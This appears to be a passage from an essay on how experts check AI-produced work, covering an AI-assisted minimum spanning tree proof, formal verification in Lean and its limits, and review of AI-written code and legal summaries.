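In all of these studies, somebody already knew the right answer, but experts increasingly have to judge work without one to check against. On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. An AI model supplied the main ideas, and the three computer scientists verified, simplified and clarified the result.

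The minimum spanning tree problem illustrates when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If a road from A to B costs 3, one from B to C costs 4, and one from A to C costs 5, building the first two connects all three towns for 7. No cheaper set exists if each unused road costs at least as much as every road on the built route between the same two towns. The road from A to C costs more than either road on the route through B, so swapping it in can't save money.

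Computer scientists have known since the 1990s how to make this check for a whole network in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. They also had a method that found the tree about as fast by making random choices, but for a long time they lacked one that did so without relying on chance.

To check the new algorithm, someone has to follow its proof, because even a million successful examples wouldn't prove that it finds the minimum spanning tree for every possible network, or that it always does so in linear time. Following the proof takes a lot of expertise, but usually less than inventing it, because the reader can examine each step without searching through the ideas that didn't work. Simplifying a proof also helps people check it, since someone who can restate an argument more briefly has probably understood it, and later readers have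 fewer steps to verify.

Software can take over much of this work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related network problem that acknowledges help from AI models, comes with files in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Computer checking is becoming necessary because many AI proofs are too big for people to digest, according to The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 48,000 hours to read and the shorter version about 211.

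Even with a computer-checked proof, a person has to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. The software confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but does not check whether it is the right statement. Proof checking can therefore miss errors, like the automatic checks that let silent defects through, although it is far more thorough about what it covers.

Most expert work has no automatic checker like Lean, and checking is sometimes nearly as hard as doing the work. A lawyer can confirm in seconds that a lease contains a sentence the model has quoted, but to confirm that the model has listed every condition for leaving, she has to read the whole lease, which is most of the work of making the list herself. Unfamiliar work also takes longer to check. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed compared reading an agent's code to reading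 someone else's handwriting, and some developers felt they had to review all the code again after every correction.

Experts can make a model's work easier to check by deciding beforehand what they will need to see. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. The lawyer who asked for the lease wording behind each condition could also ask for a list of the clauses that the model treated as irrelevant. She would still have to know which of those clauses to check again.
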